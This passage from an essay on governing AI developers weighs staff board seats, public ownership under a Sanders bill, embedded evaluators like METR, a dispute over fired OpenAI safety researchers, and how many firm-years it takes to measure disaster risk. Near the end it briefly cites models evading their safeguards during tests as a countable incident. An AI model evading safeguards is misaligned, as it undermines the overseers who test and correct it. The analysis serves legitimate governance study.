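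| Proposal | Who elects? | How many votes? | Which harms do they bear? | What do they know? | What can they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreras's staff chamber | Staff | Equal to the shareholders' chamber | Lost jobs and share value, plus their part of any public harm | A lot about the models | Main strategic decisions |
| Spanish committee's board seats | Staff | A third, or half above 1,000 employees | The same | A lot about the models | Little with a third, contested decisions with half |
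| Sanders's bill | Seven presidential appointees | As many seats as half the stock can win | Their part of any public harm | Depends on the appointees | Anything the board decides, if they win a majority |
| El-Sayed's plan | Officials or voters | Just over half | Their part of any public harm | Depends on the appointees | Anything the board decides |
| Council with a board seat | Depends on the company | One seat | Their part of any public harm | What the company tells them | Nothing alone |
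| Golden share | An outside body | A veto on named violations | Depends on the holder | What the company tells them | Only the named violations |

Even a board majority cannot stop a release that managers never bring to the board. In Germany, certain types of transaction need the supervisory board's consent, and an AI developer's charter could require board consent for major model releases. Ferreras's phrase "main strategic decisions" might cover these releases, but an explicit rule would leave less room for argument.

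### Are AI staff like the workers studied in Europe?

AI researchers could be less cautious than most German or Finnish workers. A leading researcher can often move to a competitor, whereas a machinist who has spent 20 years at one plant may never find another job as good. The evidence that worker directors discourage acquisitions and protect jobs may therefore not apply to AI developers.

Share ownership also affects how workers vote. In the earlier example, workers with a fifth of the shares accepted a project that harms outsiders, which they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose an AI employee owns $2 million of the company's stock, and a release would raise the share price by 5 percent but add a one in 1,000 chance that the employee dies in a disaster. The employee would pay $15,000 to avoid that risk but gains $100,000 from the release, so a selfish employee votes for it, although people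 outside the company face the same risk without the gain.

Sanders's bill would halve the employee's stake, but the remaining $1 million would still gain $50,000. With these figures, only employees with less than $300,000 of stock would vote against the release out of self-interest. But many people who work on AI also care about what happens to others, and wealthy employees can more easily afford to give up money. No study shows how employees would vote.

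The Collective Intelligence Project shares some of these doubts. It warns that employees may lack necessary information, and that relying on them to serve the public is risky when a small elite stands to gain a lot of money. It still thinks employees can play a critical role in keeping AI development responsible.

AI staff already have a great deal of power when most of them agree, so a board seat would add more to the power of a minority worried about safety. With proportional voting, a group of 30 percent could win one of three staff seats. But people who think their company is reckless may quit, as Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI. If half of that minority leaves and the company replaces them with people happy with its pace, the cautious group shrinks to 15 percent and can no longer count on a seat.

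It also matters who counts as staff. Developers rely on contractors, many of them in poorer countries, to label data and remove harmful material. The Spanish committee wants companies to identify these workers and eventually include them in elections. At a developer with 4,000 employees and 40,000 data workers, the data workers would then hold 91 percent of the votes. If they each worked a tenth of full-time hours for the company and had a tenth of a vote, they would hold half.

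Data workers would have good reason to elect directors who favor better pay and conditions for them. German boards with equal numbers of worker and shareholder representatives seemed to protect the skilled workers who sat on them but not unskilled workers, so directors elected only by engineers might neglect data workers. But most data workers would know little about a model's most dangerous abilities before its release. Letting them vote could therefore make a developer treat its workers better without making its models safer.

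### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

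The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, the dispute shows why staff need to know in advance what they may tell outsiders. A clearer rule might have prevented the breach, if the researchers broke a legitimate one. But if OpenAI punished them for doing their job, researchers elsewhere in the company have reason to keep quiet. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

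Fear of dismissal can greatly reduce the chance that a problem is reported, even when several people know about it. Suppose ten researchers notice a dangerous flaw, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 89 percent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 40 percent.

Adding a staff director would not be enough to protect researchers who raise warnings. Germany's 1976 Act forbids companies to penalise worker directors for their work on the board, but a similar rule at an AI developer would cover the director and not a researcher who brought the director a warning. The director would also have a duty to keep company secrets, so a researcher who wanted to warn METR or a regulator would need separate protection.

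Ferreras thinks whistleblower protection is inadequate because companies can offset it with generous departure packages that require silence. She cites an open letter in which AI workers complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Protection also doesn't let researchers stop a release, only tell the directors about a danger. But it is still needed when directors have a vote, because they may never hear about the danger if researchers are afraid to talk.

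A developer could give staff a written right to speak to any director and to named evaluators. It could also require an independent review before dismissing someone who has recently raised a safety concern. The developer would still need to punish people who leak secrets for money or give model weights to a competitor, so the review would have to consider what the person disclosed and to whom.

### Would a public shareholder want profit too?

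Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share Senator Bernie Sanders's goals but expect the public ownership in his bill to make the government think like a shareholder and favour weaker regulation and faster adoption of AI. They point to Norway, where they think the state's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. They would rather tax AI companies and have governments build public models that compete with private ones. Switzerland has already built one, Apertus, which is more transparent than the leading commercial models but much less capable.

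This might happen because Congress would notice if delaying a model reduced the fund's payout, even though few voters would. Senator Sanders's office expects the fund to pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or more than $1,000 per person (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). If a delay reduced the fund's value by 1 percent, the annual payout would fall by $3.5 billion, or about $10 per person.

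The People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank that supports the plan, replies that critics contradict one another. Some expect a government shareholder to chase profit, while others expect it to overregulate companies. The think tank argues that the result depends on what the officials in charge want, and that ownership gives them faster and more precise control than regulation, which can take years. It cites President Trump's use of such powers to stop the Tennessee Valley Authority from outsourcing some computing jobs and to prevent U.S. Steel from closing a plant in Illinois.

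Those examples show that a government can use its power as an owner at the expense of profit. But both interventions protected jobs, which voters notice and reward. German savings banks similarly lend more when local politicians face an election. A commission might readily intervene to prevent layoffs but overlook a small chance of a disaster that voters haven't heard of.

The economist Dean Baker objects that public ownership would give more power to politicians whom the bill's supporters distrust. The People's Policy Project answers that they already have this power, since Trump has pressured many companies in which the government owns nothing. It adds that he shut down Anthropic's Fable model without owning any shares. If so, the government does not need shares to stop a model, but board seats might still help it learn about a danger earlier.

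Another worry is that the government would damage the companies it took over, as Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, argues in *What AI nationalization could really look like*. This argument is strongest when a company's value depends on people who can leave. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose turning the two developers into public laboratories if investors abandon them, and paying their staff at civil service rates. Staff unhappy with that arrangement could leave.

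Schneier and Sanders say a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so a government that took over a developer and lost its best researchers might soon own little more than data centres. They propose the takeover only after a market collapse, when competitors might no longer be able to offer much higher pay. If one developer failed while its rivals prospered, its staff would be much harder to keep.

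The scholar Cecilia Rikap argues that owning a company is not the same as controlling it, and that American ownership would be unfair to people elsewhere whose data also trained the models. She wants international democratic control instead. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* summarises her view and agrees that public ownership alone does not determine who makes the decisions.

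Her point about other countries matters most for harms that fall mainly abroad, such as low pay for data workers or interference in a foreign election. An American commission would have little reason to prevent them. It would have more reason to prevent a disaster that threatened everyone, because the danger to Americans alone would justify a great deal of caution.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* that investors would expect the government to rescue companies it partly owned. The bill bars the fund from paying for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for them with other money. Investors who expected a rescue might accept bigger risks, as the shareholders of insured thrifts did.

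### One owner, several competitors

The American Action Forum objects that a single commission would hold half of every major AI company and give all its directors the same goals. Competing companies might start to coordinate, which could mean higher prices and fewer new products. The bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competitors' conduct, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban.

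The ban could be a serious weakness for safety. A shareholder with half of every company could make them all pause together, which would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. The bill appears to rule this out, because a joint pause would coordinate how competitors behave. Congress could add an exception for serious safety risks, but it would have to stop companies from using the exception to limit competition for profit.

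Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan a joint safety body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A federal agency oversees that organisation, but Austin points out that the AI body would have no equivalent supervisor. Its members could agree on standards that suit them all and leave the public no better protected.

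### Information without votes

AI developers have recently given outsiders much more information but no board votes. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). These organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

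Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners report to a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only advise, warn and publish. Developers also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access may hesitate to criticise a company harshly, even if the company cannot block its reports.

Evaluators probably know more about a model's dangers than most directors. To see how information and votes work together, suppose a company is about to release a dangerous model. The board has a 20 percent chance of learning of the danger without evaluators and an 80 percent chance with them. If it learns of the danger, a board that puts profit first has a 20 percent chance of delaying the release, while a board that puts safety first has a 90 percent chance. The table shows the overall chance of a delay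 in each case.

| | Board that puts profit first | Board that puts safety first |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluators | 4% | 18% |
| Embedded evaluators | 16% | 72% |

With these invented figures, changing the board and adding evaluators have similar effects separately, but doing both works much better. The example shows that replacing directors may achieve little if nobody tells the new ones about the danger, and that a board may ignore even a good warning if it has strong reasons to.

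Productivity rose in Finland after firms had to consult workers through advisory bodies, which is an encouraging example of workers informing managers without having votes. But managers there could profit from what workers told them. At an AI developer, a warning that leads to a long delay may only lose shareholders money, so the board has less reason to act on it. Publishing the warning can change that if it angers customers, regulators or the company's own staff enough to make going ahead less attractive.

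### Almost 1,900 years of data

Even if some developers adopted new boards tomorrow, nobody could measure directly whether those boards prevented disasters. Suppose an ordinary developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a new kind of board halves that to 0.5 percent. Researchers usually want at most a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of firm-years they need in each group, where one firm observed for one year counts as one firm-year, is approximately

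(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly risk with an ordinary board and p₂ is the yearly risk with the new one. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent standards. With risks of 0.01 and 0.005, the study needs about 4,700 firm-years in each group, or more than 9,300 in total. Five developers produce five firm-years of data a year, so the study would take nearly 1,900 years. Even if the new board removed the risk entirely, the study would take roughly 300 years.

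This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the developers are equally divided between the two kinds of board, that the boards are assigned at random, and that a disaster at one company does not affect the others. A serious disaster would probably lead governments to change the rules for every developer, and the worst kind would kill everyone, so the study could not be finished.

A long period without disasters would also be weak evidence of lower risk. If five developers each have a 1 percent yearly risk, they have about a 37 percent chance of collectively avoiding disaster for 20 years. If the yearly risk is 0.5 percent each, the chance is about 61 percent. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should, after 20 years without a disaster, consider the lower one only about 62 percent likely.

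Researchers could learn faster from less serious events that happen more often, such as a model evading its safeguards during a test. If 20 percent of releases involved such an incident under ordinary boards and 10 percent under new ones, about 200 releases in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Five developers that each released eight models a year could produce those 400 releases in about ten years.

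Incident counts can make a careful company look dangerous. A developer that has 10 incidents and reports 9 would appear worse than one that has 20 and reports 6. El-Sayed's plan would make reporting compulsory, which would help if every company had to use the same definitions. Embedded evaluators could also check whether companies leave incidents out. Researchers would still need to learn which incidents make a catastrophe more likely, because a board could halve the number of minor failures without reducing that risk.
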